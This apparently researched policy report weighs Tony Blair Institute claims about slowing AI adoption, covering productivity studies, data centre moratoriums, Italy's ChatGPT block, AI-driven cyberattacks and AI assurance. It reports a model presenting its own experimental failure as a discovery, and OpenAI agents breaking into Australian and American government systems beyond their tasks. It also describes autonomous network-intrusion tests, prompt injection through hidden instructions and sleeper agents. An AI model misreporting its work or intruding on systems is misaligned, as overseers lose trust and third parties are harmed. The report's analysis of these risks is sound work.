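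Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately, defining value as what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. A developer might use AI to build in one hour a tool that would have taken ten, but if the tool is only worth an hour of anyone's time, the developer hasn't gained much. People with AI do more of the tasks that AI makes easy, including some that nobody would have bothered with before, as the business department found.

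Productivity is also hard to measure in public services. Statisticians have traditionally assumed that much of central government's output equals what the government spends on it, because services such as policy advice have no market price. Under that convention, a ministry does not count as more productive when its staff write better advice in less time.

Reorganisation takes longest. Economists who study general-purpose technologies describe a "J-curve", in which a firm's measured productivity stagnates or dips while it spends money and staff time on training, new software and redesigned procedures, and the gains come later. American productivity growth didn't speed up until the mid-1990s, long after offices had filled with computers. Humlum and Vestergaard think their results fit the early part of such a curve. They may be right, but a technology that never pays off would also show widespread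 use, a lot of spending and no visible return at this stage.

Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI, and there are signs that its work has sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The range was wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic is also very different from a typical employer, because it builds the tools, its staff know them extremely well, and a computer can check much of the work.

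### Old results and new models

The Copilot trials and the Danish records mostly cover 2024, and the slowdown METR found dates from the first half of 2025. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and can carry out long tasks instead of suggesting the next few lines of code.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the context, use the tools and meet the standard expected of staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the marking criteria on average. They counted this as failure because a manager would have sent every piece back. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery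 about the models it was testing.

By November the best score was much higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested fully met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre.

This test measures whether AI can replace the person, which is a harder standard than whether it can help. A draft that is four-fifths right may save its user hours, or waste hours if the errors are hard to find. The standard matters for the economic figures because a firm saves far more when nobody has to check the work. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as models meet this standard on more tasks. This has already happened with simple chart-making, which they dropped from the test because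 Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

If progress comes this way, past results are a poor guide to future gains. Firms might see almost no gains for several years, then large gains quickly once models can do whole jobs unsupervised.

### What waiting has cost so far

An organisation that ignored AI until the end of 2025 probably lost a little by doing so. If its office staff could have saved 20 minutes a day and put half of that to good use, it missed out on roughly 2% more output from them. The tools would still have been worth buying, and a government that refused to let its staff use them would have wasted a modest amount of money. Microsoft's list price for Copilot was about $30 a month, so if an hour of a civil servant's time costs £30, a licence pays for itself by saving less than three minutes of useful time a day.

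The earlier calculation that a three-year delay would lose about 15% of a year's output assumed that AI would add half a percentage point to growth every year for a decade. Executives expect roughly that much, but most haven't seen it yet. The trials make the assumption believable because they show savings that firms have only begun to turn into output.

The evidence on reorganisation supports Blair's warning more than the evidence on time saved does. If the slow part is learning where AI makes mistakes, who should check its work and which procedures to drop, a company that starts late can buy the best model immediately and still face years of that learning. Better models should shorten the process because they need less checking, but companies will still have to find out which tasks are safe to hand over. This supports starting early with trials that measure output. It gives much less support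 to introducing AI everywhere at once, because the firms studied by Chen and Stratton produced code faster than their reviewers could handle.

It is also unclear whether slower adoption would protect young workers, the group people worry about most. In Denmark, early-career jobs shrank about as much at employers that held back from chatbots as at other employers. If AI is causing the decline, it is affecting the whole job market, and one employer can do little to stop that by holding back. Slowing adoption across a whole country might help its graduates for a while, but none of these studies compares countries that did and didn't restrict AI.

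## What happened where governments restricted AI

The Tony Blair Institute objects to moratoriums in Dublin and the United States that limit where companies can build data centres. Scotland's parliament voted for a similar pause five days before Blair's warning. Restrictions on using AI would test Blair's argument better, but they are rarer, and the best-studied one lasted only four weeks.

### Dublin

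Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. Most are around Dublin, where the grid was running short of capacity. In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if this suited the electricity system's needs. The operators had to consider whether the area was already short of power, whether the data centre could generate its own, and whether it could cut its demand when supplies were tight.

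The CRU held that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the criteria were so demanding that they amounted to a moratorium, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, didn't expect to connect any more data centres in Dublin until 2028.

Data centres in Ireland that already had contracts kept growing. Their electricity use rose by roughly three-quarters between 2021 and 2024, reaching 22% of the national total. The restriction slowed later growth, but Ireland still had one of the highest concentrations of data centres in the world.

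The CRU replaced the 2021 rules on 12 December 2025. A data centre that needs more than about 10 megawatts (MW) must now provide generating capacity on site or nearby that it can turn on when needed, plus new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual demand, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported that these data centres must also supply electricity to the wider market.

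Ireland, TBI's main European example of a blunt restriction, ended up with a version of the policy TBI prefers. TBI's July commentary recommends much the same measures, including on-site generation, storage and flexible demand. TBI could fairly reply that Ireland took four years to adopt them.

Ireland did lose, or at least delay, some investment. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre, partly because the grid lacked capacity. Nobody knows how many other projects went elsewhere, because companies rarely announce projects they decide not to propose. The new grid policy hasn't removed the other obstacles. Up to ten appeals stalled a €1 billion project in Westmeath (The Irish Times, *Plans for €1bn Westmeath data centre stalled*, 2026). In October 2026 the council in Waterford turned down another, saying Kilmeaden would lose its "village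 character" (The Irish Times, *Data centres plan in Co Waterford refused planning permission after backlash*, 2026).

There is no sign that the restriction held back Irish use of AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 8% of Irish firms used AI in 2023 and 15% in 2024, compared with 8% and 13.5% across the EU. Microsoft estimated that about 45% of Ireland's working-age people used AI in late 2025, the fourth-highest share in the world. Ireland has a young, English-speaking workforce and many technology companies, so it might have ranked high even without the restriction. But if a shortage of new data centres seriously hampered adoption, Ireland is one of the first places where the effect should have appeared.

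### Scotland

The charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland counted 24 proposed "hyperscale" data centres in Scotland and put their combined demand at 6,230 MW. "Hyperscale" is a loose term for sites with thousands of servers. Computer Weekly warned that many such plans are speculative, because developers often publicise projects that have neither planning consent nor a grid connection. But even one of them, the proposed Cato data centre in Fife, could eventually use as much electricity as 1.6 million typical households, or 7.7% of what Scotland generated in 2024, according to a briefing by the Scottish Parliament's researchers, SPICe Spotlight's *Data centres* (2026).

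On 16 September 2026 the Scottish Parliament debated the Scottish Greens' call for a moratorium. It passed an amended motion saying it believes no decisions on applications for hyperscale data centres should be made until the government has published national planning guidance. Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026) reports that the governing Scottish National Party, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for the motion, the Conservatives and Reform voted against it, and the Greens abstained. The motion also asked the government to define "hyperscale", which the Parliament had not yet defined.

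A motion like this expresses an opinion and doesn't change planning law, but ministers could have put it into effect. As the parliamentary researchers explain, Scotland effectively blocks new coal mines and fracking through a policy of "no support". Councils must tell ministers before approving such a project, and ministers can then "call in" the application and refuse it. Ministers said data centre approvals before Christmas were "unlikely" but declined to use their powers to rule them out. Euronews' *Scotland puts brakes on hyperscale AI data centre boom* (2026) made the vote sound more definite than it was.

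The binding change, announced separately that day, is that applications for data centres above 50 MW now need an environmental impact assessment (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Large datacentre planning applications to face new environmental impact assessments*).

One of the most disputed applications is for a 300 MW data centre at Larbert, near Falkirk. The developer, Apatura, says it could bring nearly £1 billion of investment and thousands of jobs. The site is a few hundred metres from a hospital, and more than 5,000 people had objected by the time the consultation closed, according to Central FM's *Consultation closes on Larbert AI data centre*. The objectors raised concerns about noise, air pollution and health. The vote didn't stop the planning process. That same evening, Kat Jones, who runs Action to Protect Rural Scotland, went from the debate to a packed sports hall in Larbert, where the planning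 committee was hearing evidence (Jones 2026, *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next*).

The government has promised the guidance by the end of December. If it meets that deadline, the pause will have lasted about three months, too short to affect the Scottish economy. The motion allowed a year, and developers may reasonably worry that the date will slip. But a short delay while the government writes rules is hardly the retreat from technology that Blair warned about.

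### The United States

Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centres by early October 2026 (KGTV, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). The count in June was just over 300, with most passed in 2026 (Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). Voters seem to support these restrictions. By 4 November they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Days later, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027.

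The restrictions are less drastic than the count suggests. The United States has almost 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so 500 is a little over 1% of them. When there were about 300 bans, they had delayed only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those projects totaled 2.3 gigawatts (GW), compared with the 38 GW the industry expected to open in 2027.

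This probably understates the effect. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, notes that governments increasingly act before any developer has proposed a project. Such a ban delays no project when it passes, but it may send a later one elsewhere. If that project goes to the next county, the first county loses the tax revenue, but the country loses very little.

Wider bans would be harder to avoid. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that New York has the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, but that other states were hesitant to follow it in August. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes safeguards, but Congress has not passed their bill.

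A national halt to data centre construction in the United States would make computing scarcer and more expensive for everyone, including a clinic in Dublin. The International Energy Agency estimates that the country accounted for 45% of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024. TBI's fear that moratoriums slow innovation is therefore much more plausible for a national halt than for a county moratorium in Oklahoma.

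### Data centres and household bills

TBI says people have linked data centres to their rising energy costs "whether or not the causal connection exists", but does not examine the connection. Data centres do affect energy costs in some places, and can either raise or lower them.

Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations whose cost hardly changes with use. If a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps cover those costs, and everyone else's share falls. If the grid is full, someone has to build more capacity, and scarce power gets more expensive in the meantime.

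In 2025 Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, generally fell in the American states where electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019. That is consistent with grids having spare capacity, but the pattern may not hold for the much larger demand now arriving.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future. In the auction for 2025–26, the price rose roughly ninefold. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the total cost. Households use a bit over a third of the grid's electricity, so if they paid in proportion to their use, the added cost would be roughly $130 a year per household. In 2024, Virginia's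 legislative auditors estimated that growing demand, mostly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

The Scottish Greens have put the possible rise in British bills at £317 a year. Voltgrid News' *Chapelcross 1 GW Data Center* (2026) describes this as a modelled scenario rather than a forecast. The figure is based on about 30 projects totalling almost 9.7 GW, many of which may never open. CX Tech, which wants to build a 1,000 MW data centre at Chapelcross in southern Scotland, called claims of higher bills "completely incorrect" because it would use dedicated renewable power. That answer is incomplete, because a data centre also runs on calm nights, when wind and solar farms produce very little. On windy days, though, Scotland often has more power than the grid can carry south, and British customers pay wind farms to switch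 off. A data centre in the right place could use some of that power.

How regulators divide the costs of data centres matters as much as how many they allow. In 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres around Columbus. It resumed in 2025, after the state regulator approved a rule requiring data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Proposals waiting for a connection then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This supports TBI's view that good rules work better than a permanent ban, although the utility used a moratorium to gain time to write them.

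### What a country loses by not hosting data centres

The most obvious loss is investment, but much of the money goes on imported chips. CX Tech describes Chapelcross as a £16.5 billion project that would support 750 construction jobs and 450 permanent ones, or about £37 million for each permanent job. Holyrood's *Scotland could block hyperscale data centres over environmental concerns* (2026) cites an industry estimate that data centres could add £44 billion to the British economy by 2035. If that is a total for the decade, it is about 0.15% of national income a year.

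Tax revenue can be a much bigger benefit for a small place. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, estimates that it collects $26 in tax from them for every dollar it spends on services for them. A county that turns data centres away may have to tax its residents more or cut its schools budget.

A country loses very little speed by using data centres abroad. Sending a question from Dublin to Sweden and back takes a few hundredths of a second, while a chatbot may take several seconds to answer. Some industrial control systems do need computers nearby. Control over the data centre matters more than speed, especially for health records and other sensitive data. But a government has only limited control over an American-owned data centre in its country, because the company still decides which models to run and must obey American law.

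In return, residents keep land and grid capacity for other uses. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some new housing in west London might wait until the mid-2030s for an electricity connection, partly because data centres had taken the capacity. Water use has so far been a smaller problem in Scotland than campaigners sometimes suggest. Scotland's 13 existing data centres use about 0.006% of the public supply, according to Scottish Water, though the proposed ones are far larger.

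Singapore, like Ireland, limited data centre construction for years and is still among the heaviest users of AI. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using about 7% of its electricity, and resumed with a small, selective scheme in 2022. Many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead, and Singapore lost that investment. But Microsoft estimates that about 61% of Singapore's working-age people used AI in late 2025, more than anywhere except the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and Ireland are both rich and already had many data centres, so neither case shows how a poorer country with none would fare.

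### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in the country. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

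The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected software developers. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

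In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky published a larger study of the same block, with more than 36,000 users, which cast doubt on this result. Less experienced developers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced developers became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on bad suggestions from an early model. The Italian block therefore doesn't prove that banning AI halves output.

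Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares of less exposed ones. Four weeks without a chatbot could not have cost the companies nearly that much, so investors may have feared that stricter rules would follow.

Scientists have got around a longer restriction. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, and China's government also blocks it. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy searched the abstracts of scientific papers for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". They estimated that by August 2023 scientists in countries without legal access were using ChatGPT slightly more than scientists elsewhere. Many of them write in English as a second language, so they had more reason to want help.

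This evidence can't show whether restricting AI makes a country poor. Four weeks is too short for a firm to fall behind its competitors, and too many other things affect a single country's growth. A test would need to compare several countries that restricted similar uses for years with comparable countries that didn't.

Because the restrictions were easy to evade, these cases also provide little evidence about the organisations Blair most wants to change. A programmer can get around a block in minutes, but a hospital or tax office will usually obey it. If a government banned ordinary uses of AI for several years, public services would probably suffer more than software developers would.

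## Whether slower adoption makes a country less secure

Blair also warned that countries that hold back from AI will be less secure. Most of the evidence on this dates from 2026, some of it from after he spoke. It shows that AI is making attacks on computer networks cheaper, whether or not a government adopts it. The evidence that using more AI protects a government is much less clear, because each AI system it installs gives attackers a new target.

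### How TBI makes the claim

Koopman reported that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) warned in September that "doing less" may harm national security in the long term. TBI had developed the idea in January in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how countries can keep control over AI they don't make. In the foreword, Blair wrote that countries unable to use the best systems would come to depend on those that can and be "less able to defend themselves".

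In September Blair also argued that AI must be at the heart of intelligence operations, according to Harding. Intelligence agencies collect far more messages and images than their analysts can study, so software that sorts and translates them is useful. But they don't seem slow to adopt AI. Privacy International, a campaign group, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) that the agencies appear to use AI in many ways already, almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its own agencies from many rules. A public backlash can't do much to slow these uses if people don't know about them.

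Intelligence work can also go wrong for reasons other than a shortage of processing power. The Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that Blair's government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with a certainty the intelligence didn't justify. An AI summary that dropped the analysts' caveats would make that mistake easier to repeat.

### What AI can do for attackers

Criminals and hostile states will use AI whether or not their targets do. The best recent evidence of what they could do with it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports the institute's hardest test yet of whether a model can break into an organisation's network without human help.

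AISI spent five months building a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's earlier simulations contained a planted way in, but this one had none and followed much of the standard security advice. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI told them to take administrator control of the research division's systems and gave them no other guidance.

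*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It was only in April that AISI reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

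Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that some of the test's conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

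Other conditions may have made the attack harder. AISI's network lacked the clutter of old systems often found in real networks. The model could also have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding it.

The test therefore can't show how often these models would break into a real bank. But the price matters even if they usually fail, because an attacker who succeeded once in a hundred tries, at $168 each, would pay about $17,000 for each network breached.

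Irregular's outside evaluation in September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reassuring. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's test is decent evidence that the models meet the second criterion, but it can't establish the first because it used a single simulated network.

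Ordinary customers get Astra with its safeguards on, but these don't stop every misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards offer much less protection on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. AISI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, criminals could have a free equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since February.

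Real attacks have changed more slowly than test results. When Blair gave his warning, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and used software designed for authorised security testing together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

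### What AI can do for defenders

AI also helps people find flaws before attackers do. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI has found widespread flaws in internet-connected devices faster and more cheaply than people could.

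AI can also help with routine security work. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that rechecked 9,967 serious security alerts and changed the rating of 75% of them. This could save security staff a lot of time if the agent is right, but they may never look at an alert it wrongly downgrades.

A country gets some of this help without adopting AI. A tax office that uses Linux benefits when Linux's developers use AI to find a flaw, but only if the office installs the fix. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong, so a large number of fixes puts organisations that are slow to install them in more danger. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber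 chief* (2026)). Replacing old computers and installing updates would help, and neither requires a government to adopt AI.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued on the day of Blair's warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't let an agent shut down a ward's systems at noon to install an update, even an urgent one. Some of the slowness Blair complains about is therefore sensible and isn't caused by public hostility.

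### Relying on foreign suppliers

Most countries will have to get their best AI from abroad. Song and colleagues report that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, and that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. TBI recommends that countries secure access to foreign systems while keeping enough capacity at home to run critical services if a supplier cuts them off. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, recommends a similar approach, which it calls "managed interdependence".

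TBI's paper warns that foreign models are hard to audit and may contain "sleeper agents", meaning harmful behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it. A model might also write less secure code for users in a rival country. Suppliers' governments can also set conditions on access. The United Arab Emirates accepted export controls and limits on its work with China to get access to advanced American computing.

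Critics of Britain's approach had already argued that access isn't enough. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) wrote that Britain clearly has access to advanced technology, but "access without enforcement power creates structural vulnerability". Its examples were a government that can't audit the algorithms managing its energy grid or contest the terms that govern its health data. Another Cambridge brief, ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), warned that Britain's investment strategy could end in "managed dependence".

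TBI also wants governments to have the skills to evaluate and govern AI, so its main disagreement with the Bennett School is over timing. TBI wants countries to adopt AI widely while they build those skills, whereas the Bennett School's argument implies that a government should be able to audit an algorithm before letting it run the grid.

The Bennett School has the stronger argument for critical services, because a supplier gains power over a country as the country uses more of its products. A tax office that has redesigned its procedures around a foreign model can't easily go back if the supplier withdraws it. TBI's plan to rebuild government around AI would therefore make a country more dependent on its suppliers unless it kept a workable alternative. Relying on foreign cloud companies would also benefit Oracle, whose co-founder is TBI's largest known backer.

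Refusing to use AI wouldn't make a government independent either, because it would still need people who understand the systems others might use against it. Britain knows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a network partly because AISI employs people who could test it before release. A government can have that expertise without putting AI in every department.

### AI systems as a way in

An AI assistant that reads emails and documents may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in them. If it can also move money or open confidential files, an outsider whose instructions it follows can do those things too. Ordinary software also has flaws, but it doesn't usually treat the text it processes as instructions.

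The AI agents that got into government systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, not to the governments. On 18 June, one of them got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that handles welfare and health payments, while researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI project. OpenAI took three months to disclose this, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, called the incident arguably the first breach of a government network by an AI system. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called it "obviously unacceptable".

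Within days, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also targeted American government websites during testing. The agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and tried to hack the Department of Education's website (DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

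These agencies would have been just as exposed if they had never used AI, so the incidents are poor evidence that adopting AI makes a government vulnerable. They do show that people who use AI agents can endanger others. The agent in Australia had a harmless research task, and if a company or ministry gives an agent a similar task, that agent could also break into somebody else's system.

### Whether to adopt faster or more carefully

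Nobody has shown that countries which adopt AI slowly suffer more or worse attacks. AISI's test measured only how well AI could attack, because the network had no human or AI defenders responding to intruders. A more direct test of Blair's claim would repeat the experiment with AI defending the network and count how many attacks still succeeded. Incident reports can't answer the question either, because they depend on what victims notice and what companies admit, and they rarely show whether an attack would have succeeded without AI.

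Still, the evidence is good enough to support fast adoption for some uses and caution for others. Organisations should be quick to use AI to find and fix flaws, because attackers can already look for the same flaws cheaply. They should be slower to give AI systems access to money, personal records or machinery. Limiting what each system can do, and requiring a person to approve large payments, would reduce the damage if a system were hijacked. A government that gave every official an AI assistant but left its old computers unpatched would probably become less secure, despite adopting AI quickly.

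The same evidence gives governments a reason to want slower frontier development. Each new model that is better at hacking creates urgent work for defenders, and a few months between such models would help them. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for global rules on AI and told governments and businesses to prepare for deep and complex cyber disruption, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026). Slower frontier development wouldn't stop anyone from using today's models for defence. But it would give defenders little extra time unless the developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, slowed down too.

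## Independent testing and AI in government as the alternative

TBI wants more independent testing and a government redesigned around AI, as an alternative to slowing adoption or leaving AI companies unchecked. Testing could help hospitals and banks buy AI with more confidence, but Britain's testing of the most powerful models depends on their developers' cooperation. The redesign would have to start from old computers and badly coordinated data.

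### How AI assurance works

Suppose a hospital wants software that listens to consultations and writes up the notes. The seller says the software is accurate, but the hospital can't easily check. AI assurance is meant to solve this problem.

Private firms would have to do most of the testing. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. They concentrate on the most advanced models and couldn't check every product that uses one. Testing the model alone wouldn't be enough, because a good model can still write bad notes if a hospital ward is noisy or the software struggles with local accents.

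Private testing creates a conflict of interest, because the company selling the AI usually pays the tester and may switch to another if the tester is strict. Some testing firms may also want to sell AI to the same customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's assurance industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and name Faculty as one of its firms. Faculty, which wrote a report with TBI in 2024, also builds AI for government.

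The tester then needs a standard to test against. For the note-taking software, that could be a maximum rate of invented symptoms. The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, instead covers how a company manages its AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. A company could meet it and still sell inaccurate software. Similarly, a German certification company approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer that was secretly filling its implants with industrial silicone.

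Standards for frontier models are harder to write. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, but someone else has to set the acceptable limit.

Someone also has to check the testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service, which already checks laboratories and certification companies, certify the firms that meet them. AISI is a research body, so ministers would have to widen its remit. The government's 2025 plan for the industry started with individuals rather than firms, by bringing experts together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future AI assurance profession.

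The consequences of a failed test matter most. If the note-taking software fails, the hospital can refuse to buy it, and the regulator can take it off the market if it counts as a medical device. If AISI finds that a frontier model is dangerous, it can tell the company and the government, but it has no power to stop the release.

A pass can also go out of date. The supplier might replace the underlying model a week after the test, so a useful certificate would have to expire after any major change.

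### What AISI can't make companies do

On 22 September 2026, the day after Blair's warning, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. No law entitles AISI to see a model, so it couldn't object on legal grounds.

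AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the alarming results in December. But the decision to restore access was up to the White House and the companies, and Britain could do little except ask.

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. AISI set out technical practices the same day, but neither these nor its tests have legal force.

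The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants to change that. It opened its inquiry the day after Narayan's statement became public, following evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the British system. AISI has no legal right of access to models. Companies don't have to report incidents or provide evidence of safety before a release, and nobody independent has to verify their claims. Ministers have no power to halt a dangerous model. The committee also found too little protection for whistleblowers and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as models that anyone can download.

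Like TBI, the committee wants AI to spread through the economy. It cites an estimate that Britain's economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that AI won't spread unless people trust it. It concludes that trust requires legislation, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. TBI might accept some of this. Its earlier paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* conceded that many regulators lack money, powers and expertise, and that frontier AI may need a more centralised approach.

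A British law requiring access to models would have limits. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain makes up only about 3% of the world economy, so a company might release its models in Britain late or not at all. The White House could also tell American companies to refuse access. However, the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to demand access to the most capable models, and American companies still sell them there. Britain has a smaller market, but its demand for access would be less unusual now than it would have been in 2023.

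### Whether testing and regulation increase use

TBI and the committee both assume that people will use AI more if they have better reasons to trust it. Surveys offer some support for this. In the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, about four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight and independent checks. But it is easy to favour safeguards in a survey, and these answers don't show that people would use AI more.

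Experiments provide somewhat better evidence. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people how they would feel about AI in various situations, with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high, as in medicine. The situations were imaginary, and people might pay less attention to labels in real life.

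Regulation may instead discourage the managers who decide whether a firm buys AI. In a 2022 randomized experiment with more than 1,000 American managers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues showed some of them information about possible AI regulations. Those managers attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software. Some of that caution could be sensible, but it is still a drawback that TBI would have to expect from its own proposals if assurance became compulsory.

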